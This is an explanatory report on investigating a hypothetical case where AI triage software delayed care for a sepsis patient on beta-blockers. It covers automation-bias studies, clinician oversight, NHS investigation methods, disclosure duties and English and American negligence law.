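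To find the problem herself, she would have had to open the medication list, notice the beta-blocker, remember that it can hide a fast pulse, and realise that the risk score depended on the pulse. An investigator can time a colleague going through these steps on a test record. If the steps take two minutes and 60 patients arrive during a shift, checking every patient would take two hours. A hospital that relies on this check has to provide the staff to do it.

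Investigators also need to know what the hospital had told the clinician about the tool. The training slides may have given its overall accuracy without mentioning heart drugs, or left out that the language model reads the risk score. Investigators should also ask what happened when nurses disagreed with the software. If overriding it required a written justification and accepting its advice took one click, the hospital had made it easier to agree.

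### Why later accounts can mislead

By the time investigators interview the nurse, she knows that the woman developed septic shock. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easily they could have foreseen it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. The nurse may sincerely remember worrying about the woman's confusion when she did not, or blame herself for missing a sign that looks important only now.

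People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. If the nurse says she gave the woman low priority because her pulse was normal, that may be true, or she may be repeating what she read on the screen. Her account has a similar weakness to the language model's rationale. But she can report things that no log contains, such as a colleague telling her that the score was usually right.

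The outcome also biases the people who review her decision. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in cases that differed only in how badly the patient was injured. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Investigators can reduce this bias by giving outside reviewers the woman's record only up to triage, mixed with the records of patients who recovered.

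Investigators should interview the nurse soon after the event, before anyone tells her about the beta-blocker. She should first describe the evening from memory, then look at the screen as it appeared at the time, and only then see the log. Investigators should keep a record of each account. If she first says that she went by the score, and a month later says that she went by the pulse, the first account is usually better evidence.

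### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments on other clinicians show how likely someone in the nurse's position would be to follow bad advice. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave written cases of respiratory failure to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, with or without an image meant to explain them. Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

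Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by only 2.3 points when the model was biased, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the explanatory images highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An investigator therefore can't assume that a clinician would have recognised a fault just because evidence of it was on the screen.

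Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI product was fictitious, so the experiment measures trust in supposed AI advice, not how well a real system performs.

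Later trials have tested the effect of wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

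The doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

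The trial's results show that doctors do worse with partly wrong AI advice than with correct advice. Because every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, the results don't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. Investigators who want to know what would have happened to the woman without the software need a comparison with unaided staff, as in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

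A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 doctors trained in AI, who used ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other types of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than a model's own mistakes, which those models might share.

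The evidence on showing clinicians the model's reasoning is mixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the other two made no clear difference.

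Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors catch errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses do not clearly show this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 25.0% to 30.6% with the bare diagnosis, and 63.3% to 80.0% with the ranked list. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few difficult cases could have affected these rates. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the chain of thought did not reduce the effect of misleading answers on them, although the estimates were very imprecise.

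### Noticing that a system has failed

A doctor may reject one wrong answer without realising that the system is malfunctioning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, and its accuracy then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

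The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to record their own judgement before the AI's appeared, which should encourage independent thinking. Their initial judgements did not become less accurate, but after seeing the AI's answers they scored only 52% in the final block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. They also lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

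A nurse's statement that the software seemed to work normally is therefore weak evidence that it did. However, the study used a laboratory task with a rapid and extreme failure, and 46% of participants had no professional experience.

There is much less evidence from ordinary care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used static written cases or structured tasks. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients. Its researchers could not tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its text. The comparison did not test what doctors would do if the chatbot were wrong.

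### The clinician as a safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that hospitals cannot rely on clinicians to catch AI errors. In its example, a specialist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it takes documentation and reassurance, and if the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. The paper objects that this shifts responsibility for the system's safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, Lancet, 2026) makes a similar case and describes much human oversight as symbolic.

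Some advocates of AI accept that clinicians are a weak check and conclude that the software should decide alone. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that keeping humans involved may make care worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says AI alone has already done so on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that such studies do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. In a survey that eMarketer cites, 99% of physicians wanted doctors to keep the final say over AI-assisted recommendations, though physicians, like the advocates of AI, have a stake in who decides.

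The heart-sound experiment supports part of each argument. While the AI was 90% reliable, the participants did worse than the AI alone. Once it was failing, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. A hospital relying on the AI alone would have got every classification in the last block wrong.

Clinicians are therefore a useful but unreliable safeguard. An investigation that ends with "the nurse should have checked" has found only that one weak safeguard failed. Reminding staff to be careful is unlikely to prevent the next case. Investigators still need to ask why the error wasn't caught by another safeguard, such as monitoring of the model's results or a rule that a senior doctor sees every newly confused patient.

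### Applying the NHS framework and the London Protocol

NHS hospitals in England decide how to respond to a safety event under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Each organisation publishes a plan that sets out which events it will investigate fully and which will get a shorter review. A shorter review might be a structured discussion in which staff go over what they expected, what happened and why the two differed. National rules require a full investigation of some events, including deaths that probably resulted from problems in care. If the woman survived and the hospital's plan did not prioritise delayed sepsis treatment, her case might get only the discussion. The hospital would then rely on staff memories and would probably never replay the software.

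Investigations under the framework are for learning, so they do not determine blame, liability or whether the harm was preventable. The hospital's safety team could conclude that the low score contributed to the delay, but it would not decide whether prompt treatment would have prevented the shock. The woman might have to bring a claim to get an expert's answer to that question.

The hospital could investigate using the London Protocol, a method first published in 2004 for analysing clinical incidents. A new edition, which Vincent and colleagues described in 2025, gives more attention to involving patients and families, examining longer periods of care, and recording what went well. Johnston and colleagues propose adapting the protocol to AI because it treats a patient's journey as a "window on the system" and looks beyond individual actions.

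The hospital first assembles a team that includes an emergency clinician from another department, a specialist in how people work with equipment, and someone who can run the models. It offers support to the woman, her family and the nurse, and asks the vendors to preserve both systems. The team then collects the records, interviews those involved and observes triage on a similarly busy evening. The team might see, for example, that nurses read the colour of the risk score from across the room and rarely open the text.

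Next, the team builds a timeline. It should start before the woman arrived and include the hospital's decision to buy the triage model, the model's testing and latest update, and the prescription of the beta-blocker. The team uses the timeline to identify problems in her care and things that went well. For instance, the nurse recorded the confusion correctly, and staff gave fluids promptly once the woman's blood pressure fell. The team then looks for the factors behind each problem. The table applies the protocol's traditional groups of factors to the case, with invented findings.

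| Group | Possible finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The beta-blocker slowed her pulse, and she was too confused to list her medicines | Medical history, a doctor's opinion |
| Task and technology | The normal pulse lowered the risk score, which drove the written recommendation | Replay |
| Individual staff | The nurse knew what beta-blockers do but not that the score relied on the pulse | Interview, training slides |
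| Team | Nobody had the job of questioning a low score | Observation, job descriptions |
| Work environment | Eleven patients were waiting and two nurses were absent | Queue data, rota |
| Organisation | The hospital never tested the model on patients who take beta-blockers | Purchasing and testing records |
| Wider context | The vendor's contract gave the hospital no right to examine the model | Contract |

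Because a table like this can make every factor look equally important, the team should ask whether changing each one would have changed the outcome. It can test the nurse's part by giving the woman's record, without the outcome, to 60 triage nurses from similar hospitals. Twenty see the low-priority recommendation, 20 see a recommendation for urgent review, and 20 see none. If 12 of the 20 nurses who see the urgent recommendation call a senior doctor, that matches the 60% assumed in the earlier calculation of how likely the pulse was to have caused the shock. With so few nurses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Volunteers in a quiet room may also read more carefully than a nurse with eleven people waiting.

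The simulation also helps the team decide whether to treat the event as one nurse's mistake. If most volunteers accept the low-priority recommendation, replacing or retraining her would leave the risk in place. If nearly all call a doctor despite the recommendation, the team should find out what was different about her shift, her training or her view of the screen.

The final step is to recommend changes, each with a person responsible, a deadline and a way to measure whether it worked. In this case, the main change is to correct the triage model. Until the vendor does so, the hospital could require a senior clinician to review any newly confused patient, whatever their triage score.

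### Starting from the organisation instead

Unlike the London Protocol, which starts with one patient's journey, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with the organisation, before any particular injury, when they analysed decision-support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats safety as a problem of control, to examine the rules that produce alerts, reminders and sets of orders. These rules are not trained AI models, but a hospital has to maintain both rules and models after installing them.

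Analysts using this method first define the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom and what information comes back. For every instruction in the diagram, they ask whether it could be unsafe because someone fails to give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each unsafe case could happen.

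In the sepsis case, one unsafe action would be "The triage nurse does not request senior review when a patient has sepsis and a drug is hiding her fast pulse". The reason could be the nurse's own judgement or misleading information from the software. The nurse might also send a request that never reaches a doctor. The same diagram would show whether the people who set the model's threshold ever hear about missed sepsis cases.

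Veterans Affairs largely lacked such feedback. Three or four people managed thousands of rules, and no one was responsible for a rule after it was put into use. Nobody checked systematically whether rules still worked or matched current clinical guidelines. Some vendor rules were several versions out of date, and useful audit data were available only temporarily. Thomas and colleagues report that the technical team received no structured feedback from investigations of patient harm, even when a rule had directly caused the harm.

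That last finding matters for any inquiry based on the London Protocol. The investigators could identify the fault in the triage model and send a good report to the emergency department, but it might never reach the people who can change the software. A control diagram would show that missing connection. However, the method produces a long list of things that could go wrong and doesn't show which of them happened to the woman. A hospital could use it before installing a model, then use the London Protocol after an injury and correct the diagram based on the findings.

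### Evidence held by many organisations

Both methods depend on evidence that no single organisation holds. In *What happens when 'AI kills a patient'?* (*Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, 2026), the safety researcher Carl Macrae identifies four problems for health services: detecting that AI was involved, sharing information, explaining what happened, and agreeing who is accountable for improvement. The table lists the kinds of evidence he says an analysis needs and who probably holds each kind in the sepsis case.

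| Kind of evidence | Macrae's examples | Likely holder in the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Outcomes and care processes | Hospital |
| Experience | Patients' insights and staff practices | The woman, her family and the nurses |
| Management | Audit logs and governance records | Hospital, and the vendors for software they host |
| Organisational | Clinical pathways and local policies | Emergency department |
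| Technical | Version history and descriptions of training data | Vendors of the two systems |
| Regulatory | Validation studies and hazard analyses | Vendors and the device regulator |

After a serious event, some of these parties may fear blame or want to protect commercial information. Macrae argues for making information-sharing agreements before anything goes wrong. In this case, the hospital could have required access to a test copy of the triage model as a condition of purchase.

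Explaining the event requires expertise in clinical care, statistics, software and organisations. Macrae expects that investigators will also need AI tools to handle the volume of evidence, which raises the same questions of trust about those tools. He warns against turning frontline staff into "liability sinks", who take the blame for failures elsewhere. He wants everyone from the designer to the regulator to be responsible for making changes, and lessons from one hospital to reach the others before the harm recurs.

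Ambient scribes illustrate all four problems. Clinicians are supposed to check each note, but their attention declines quickly when the checking is repetitive, and an invented detail reads as smoothly as a true one. A wrong detail can stay in the record for years and affect the care of a patient who never learns that software wrote it.

HSSIB's investigation of scribes covers adult acute hospital care. HSSIB will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what risks they create, and how local and national bodies understand accountability for their safety. It chose the subject after hearing that adoption was outpacing understanding of the risks, and that the routes for reporting AI incidents might be too undeveloped to reveal those risks. HSSIB will use a framework developed for analysing AI systems in general, so its report, expected in summer 2027, could also help hospitals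 investigate other AI tools.

### Protected evidence and the patient's claim

The triage nurse might tell an investigator that she had stopped reading the rationales weeks earlier because they always agreed with the score. This could be the most useful fact in the case, since it would show the hospital that the rationales were not working as a check. But she may keep it to herself if the patient's lawyers could read the interview notes.

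If HSSIB ran the investigation, the law would protect what she said. A court considering disclosure would have to weigh the interests of justice against the risk of discouraging future witnesses and harming efforts to improve safety. The protection covers material that HSSIB holds for its investigation, so the woman could still ask the hospital for its own copies of her record, the software logs and the rota.

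A hospital's own investigation has no equivalent protection in England. The hospital normally shares the report with the patient, who could also seek the interview notes and replay results in a lawsuit. Documents prepared for litigation can be privileged, but only if litigation was their dominant purpose. The House of Lords set that test in 1979, when it ordered British Rail to disclose an internal report on a fatal accident. A report that a hospital writes mainly to learn from an event is therefore unlikely to be privileged.

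American hospitals can protect more from disclosure. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can prepare an analysis for an approved patient safety organisation, and most courts then cannot order its disclosure. State laws also protect many internal reviews by clinicians. The federal protection excludes medical records and other original records, so a hospital can't hide a log by attaching it to a protected report. But an analysis of the log, including replay results, could be protected.

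This is a bigger problem with AI than in most medical cases, where a claimant's expert can read the same chart and reach an independent opinion. If the vendor retires the triage model after the hospital's investigators have tested it, nobody can repeat the test. The hospital would then have the only direct evidence of what caused the score, and the woman might be unable to obtain it.

One solution is to keep interviews and opinions confidential but let the patient see the saved inputs, settings and replay results. The nurse could still speak freely, because a replay reveals nothing that she said. American aviation has a similar division. Courts cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a damages claim, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports.

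Vendors might refuse to cooperate if test results could be used against them in court. HSSIB can compel them to provide information, but an American hospital can usually rely only on its contract with the vendor. Before signing, the hospital could ask for the right to test the model and to share the results with an injured patient.

### What to tell the patient when the cause is unknown

The woman is entitled to an account long before the investigation ends. In England, regulations made under the Health and Social Care Act 2008 impose a duty of candour on healthcare providers when an unintended or unexpected incident appears to have caused, or could still cause, death or certain levels of harm. The provider must tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise, give a true account of all the facts it knows so far, and explain what further enquiries it will make. It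 must then put this in writing and later provide the results of those enquiries. An apology is not in itself an admission of liability.

The duty does not require the hospital to know the cause, and the regulations do not mention AI. But if the hospital knows that software rated the woman at low risk, that is one of the facts about the incident. In the first conversation, a doctor could tell her that:

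- two linked computer systems indicated low priority when she arrived, and staff delayed a senior review;
- her heart medicine may have hidden a fast pulse, which can be a sign of sepsis;
- the hospital does not yet know how much the software affected the nurse's decision, or whether earlier treatment would have prevented the shock;
- the hospital has asked the vendors to preserve the software and will tell her what the tests show.

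At this stage, the doctor should neither present the language model's untested rationale as the reason for the delay nor blame the nurse.

Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish uncertainty that investigators could in principle resolve from structural opacity, where a system's design prevents a meaningful explanation. They argue that resolvable uncertainty is compatible with candour, but that structural opacity undermines a clinician's ability to justify what happened. For high-risk uses such as emergency triage, they would permit the software only if individual cases can be explained.

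Replay makes that distinction less sharp, because even with an opaque model the hospital could tell the woman that a faster pulse would probably have raised her priority. If the vendor won't let the hospital run test records, its refusal is as much an obstacle as the model's design, and the hospital should tell her so.

Staff may not feel able to have this conversation. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and technical staff in one Romanian hospital and university network. On average, they correctly answered 11.6 of 20 questions about responsibility for AI errors. Those who scored higher tended to be more confident about disclosing such errors (a correlation of 0.49), though the survey can't show that knowledge produced the confidence. A hospital could have someone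 who understands the AI system join the doctor at the meeting.

Disclosure duties vary elsewhere. French law entitles an injured patient to information about the circumstances and causes of the harm within 15 days of its discovery or of the patient's request. The United States has no general federal equivalent to the English duty, but some states require disclosure. Pennsylvania, for example, gives hospitals seven days to notify a patient in writing of a serious event. Once the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of its AI Act will give people affected by certain high-risk decisions, including emergency triage, a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role.

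Some investigations will not find a cause. The hospital should then tell the woman which explanations it ruled out, which remain possible, and what evidence was missing. For example, it might tell her, "We could not determine why the system gave you a low score because the company had replaced that version." This answer is disappointing, but it is true, and it lets her decide whether to ask the company herself.

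## Negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals

To win compensation for negligence in England or the United States, the woman in the sepsis case has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage for which courts award money. Proving a fault in the software will not be enough. English judges decide almost all of these claims without a jury. In the United States, most claims settle before trial, but a jury usually decides those that don't.

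Few claims about clinical AI have reached the courts, so lawyers work mainly from older cases. In England, they also have a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026 (4 Pump Court, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). The Taskforce saw no conceptual reason why ordinary negligence law could not apply to AI failures. The statement does not bind judges, but they will probably find it persuasive, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

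### Who owes the duty

Nurses and doctors owe a duty of care to the patients they treat, and defendants rarely dispute this. The claimant usually sues the employer, which in an English hospital is an NHS trust. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work. This does not extend to AI software, because AI has no legal personality and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable.

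A trust also owes patients a non-delegable duty, so it stays responsible for their care even if it gives part of the work to someone else. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the Taskforce's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it undertook to provide. Mishcon de Reya reads the statement as making the trust liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

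This could help the woman a great deal, but the extent of the duty is unclear. The leading case, *Woodland* (2013), concerned a girl who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the education authority had to ensure that the contractors took reasonable care. On that reasoning, the woman might still have to show that somebody, perhaps the developer, was careless. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue that if a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, there was no breach and the claim fails.

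American hospitals are also liable for their employees' negligence, but many of their doctors are independent contractors, so claimants often accuse the hospital itself of negligence. In *Darling* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital whose staff had failed to act on signs that a young man's plaster cast was cutting off the blood supply to his leg, which surgeons later amputated. Courts in many other states have since accepted similar claims.

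### What counts as a breach

English judges compare a clinician with competent colleagues. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a defendant cannot win just by finding experts who would have done the same. Berz (2026) writes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that judges increasingly use clinical guidelines as evidence. A doctor who followed a guideline has a strong defence, and a doctor who departed from it needs to explain why.

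The Taskforce kept this approach for AI. According to Clyde & Co, it described reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". The experts in the sepsis case would therefore consider what a competent triage nurse would have done with eleven other patients waiting and two colleagues missing. A professional who did not understand the tool well enough, or failed to oversee its output, is more likely to lose the case. But if the hospital never told its nurses that the language model reads the risk score, their lack of understanding counts against the hospital.

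American states traditionally judged negligence by what doctors customarily do, although many now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence state courts, approved a text on malpractice that allows a jury to find customary care inadequate in some circumstances. This brings the American position closer to the one in *Bolitho*.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or not

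Whether the AI was right does not settle whether the clinician was negligent. The table sets out the main arguments in four situations.

| Situation | The claimant's best argument | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician follows wrong advice | A competent colleague would have noticed the error | The error may have been invisible at the time |
| The clinician rejects right advice | The clinician had a correct warning and no good reason to ignore it | The tool may often give false alarms |
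| The clinician follows right advice | The patient did not give informed consent, or staff carried out the treatment badly | The decision itself was sound |
| The clinician does not use an available tool | Competent colleagues would have used it | Someone has to show what the tool would have produced |

In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warns that clinicians may face allegations of negligence if they reject appropriate AI advice, and become the obvious target if they follow inappropriate advice. However, neither error is automatically negligent. A doctor who overrides a sepsis alert because another illness clearly explains the patient's symptoms may have a good defence even if the alert was right.

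A high rate of false alarms is a weaker defence than it seems for a doctor who ignored an alert. At one threshold in Michigan, only 13% of the patients flagged by Epic's newer sepsis model had sepsis, so a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 87% of the time. But sepsis can be fatal, and examining the patient more closely takes little effort. Berz cites *Marriott* (1999), in which a general practitioner did not refer a man with a head injury for further tests. The court found this indefensible even though the chance of serious harm was small.

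In the third situation, the patient suffers harm even though the advice was good. Suppose a system correctly recommends a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, and the patient has a serious bleed, which is a known risk of the drug. The bad outcome does not make the prescription negligent. The patient could still complain that nobody warned him about bleeding, because English law requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz extends this duty to the AI's weaknesses. A doctor who knows that a tool works less well for one group may have to tell patients in that group. She thinks the duty may not arise if nobody has tested the tool on the group and no weakness is known, which gives hospitals little incentive to look for one.

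The fourth situation could become more common as tools improve. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* cites the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a highly effective AI system. Berz argues that better average accuracy cannot by itself create a duty to use a tool. In her view, the duty arises only if an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors know enough about its testing and individual outputs to make an informed judgement. She points out that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary, so an individual doctor often could not have used the tool.

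A claimant also has to show what an AI tool that was not used would have found, which Clyde & Co expects to be difficult. This should be easier with image-reading software, because an expert can run the stored scan through the version that was available at the time. A language model's output would have depended on what the doctor typed.

### Relying on a convincing but unfaithful rationale

The nurse's screen accurately cited a normal heart rate, which was a medically relevant reason for low priority. In the replays, however, heart rate acted mainly through a risk score that the rationale left out. Her lawyer could argue that she acted carefully by reading the reason, comparing it with the chart and finding that it made sense. The log would weaken this argument, because she assigned the priority before she could have read the whole text.

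If she instead read every word, a later discovery that the rationale was unfaithful would not make her negligent, because judges assess conduct by what people could have known at the time. In *Roe* (1954), two men were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their spinal anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody then knew that this could happen. A hospital that took no precautions after the danger was known could not have used the same defence.

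Knowledge about language models is changing in the same way. As more clinicians learn that a model's stated reasons may have played no part in its output, they will find it harder to justify accepting a recommendation because its rationale reads well. A nurse cannot test during a shift whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output, but she can ask whether the stated facts are correct and whether they justify the decision. If most competent triage nurses would not accept a normal pulse as a reason to make a newly confused patient wait, that rationale is a poor defence whether or not it is faithful.

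The hospital is in a weaker position than the nurse. It could have run test records through the system before installing it and found that the written advice mostly followed the risk score. Instead, it displayed both, which gave staff what looked like two independent opinions. A lawyer for the woman would probably focus the claim on the decision to display both, because the hospital made it without time pressure.

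### The hospital's own faults

A claim against the hospital can concern how it chose, configured or monitored the system, or how it taught staff to use it. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce's questions include whether the organisation took reasonable steps to select the model and whether using AI was reasonable at all. A hospital that still runs the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have to explain why, given the years of published evidence against it.

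Configuration includes the alert threshold. A threshold that misses some sepsis cases may be reasonable, because a lower one would produce more false alarms and staff might start to ignore them. Under *Bolitho*, though, experts who defend the choice must have weighed its risks and benefits. The hospital would struggle to defend its threshold if nobody had recorded a reason for it or checked how many patients fell below it.

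NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on AI on 10 September 2026. It tells organisations to record which tools and versions they used at a given time, to teach staff the tools' limitations, and to keep the measurements and thresholds they use to detect drift. It also asks for audit trails that show how staff considered each output and why they followed or overrode it. These records help a hospital defend itself, but they could also prove that it knew about a falling detection rate and did nothing.

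Under the guidance, the NHS's indemnity schemes cover clinical care involving AI. They still apply when an employee treats NHS patients with a tool that the organisation has not approved, but they do not pay for defending criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS Resolution also says that clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. A claimant's lawyer could cite this advice against the triage nurse, but the hospital would then have to explain how it expected her to have time to check each result.

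Under the guidance, organisations should also ensure that clinicians can interpret an AI recommendation. A fluent rationale may appear to satisfy this even if it does not reflect how the AI reached the recommendation, so a hospital should not treat the presence of written reasons as evidence that it has complied.

### Three likely links, one unlikely chain

Suppose the woman sues the hospital for using a triage model that it should have known was unsafe for patients on beta-blockers. The replays showed a probability of at least 0.75 that the fault changed the output. Suppose she also has stronger evidence on the other two links than the investigators assumed earlier, so that the probability that a different output would have changed the nurse's decision is now 0.8, and the probability that earlier treatment would have prevented the shock is 0.6. All three figures are invented for illustration.

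Each link is more likely than not. If they are independent, the probability that all three hold is:

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36

The remaining 0.64 is divided among three other possibilities.

| What would have happened without the fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system would have given the same output | 0.25 |
| The output would have changed, but not the nurse's decision | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
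| The nurse would have called a doctor, but the woman would still have gone into shock | 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| The woman would have avoided the shock | 0.36 |

The replays gave only a minimum probability for the first link, that the fault changed the output. Even if that probability were 1, the product of the probabilities would be 0.48, still below one half.

English judges usually take such a chain one step at a time, deciding what should have happened, whether staff would then have acted differently, and whether treatment would have worked. Once they find a fact more likely than not, they treat it as established. Lord Hoffmann described this in *Re B* (2008), a child-protection case, as a binary system in which the only values are zero and one. On this approach, the woman proves each link and receives full compensation.

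The same rule can leave a claimant with nothing. In *Hotson* (1987), a boy injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital took five days to diagnose the injury. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him a quarter of his damages for the lost chance of avoiding disability. The House of Lords overturned the award because the delay had probably not caused his disability.

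To find for the plaintiff, an American jury must find each element of negligence more likely than not. All three links belong to one element, causation, and standard instructions generally don't tell jurors how to combine them. A jury that judges the links one by one might accept causation, while a jury that considers them together might doubt it.

### Why the multiplication is disputed

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) made this problem well known. If judges multiplied the probabilities of the links in a case, a claimant with three equally strong, independent links would need a probability of about 0.79 for each link for the whole case to pass one half. With five links, she would need about 0.87 for each. Lawyers can also divide almost any event into more steps, so a defendant could make a sound case look weak by describing it in more detail.

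The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that courts compare competing explanations instead of calculating probabilities. In the table, the woman's account is the most likely of the four, so she might win under that approach. The hospital could reply that it doesn't have to choose among the other three, since in all of them she would have suffered the shock anyway. If judges assessed each link separately in 1,000 claims like hers, defendants would pay in full in all 1,000, although the fault would have made no difference in about 640.

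The figure of 0.36 also depends on the links being independent. If they are not, the same three probabilities could give the whole chain a probability anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60. For example, records showing that a senior doctor was free that evening would raise the probability of two links together, because the nurse would have been more likely to call and the treatment would have started sooner and been more likely to work.

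However, if each expert's estimate already assumes that the earlier links held, multiplying the estimates is mathematically correct even if the links are not independent. Lawyers should therefore check whether they asked each expert to make that assumption, as in "Would prompt treatment have worked if the nurse had called a doctor at eight that evening?", or only asked a general question such as "Would prompt treatment have worked?"

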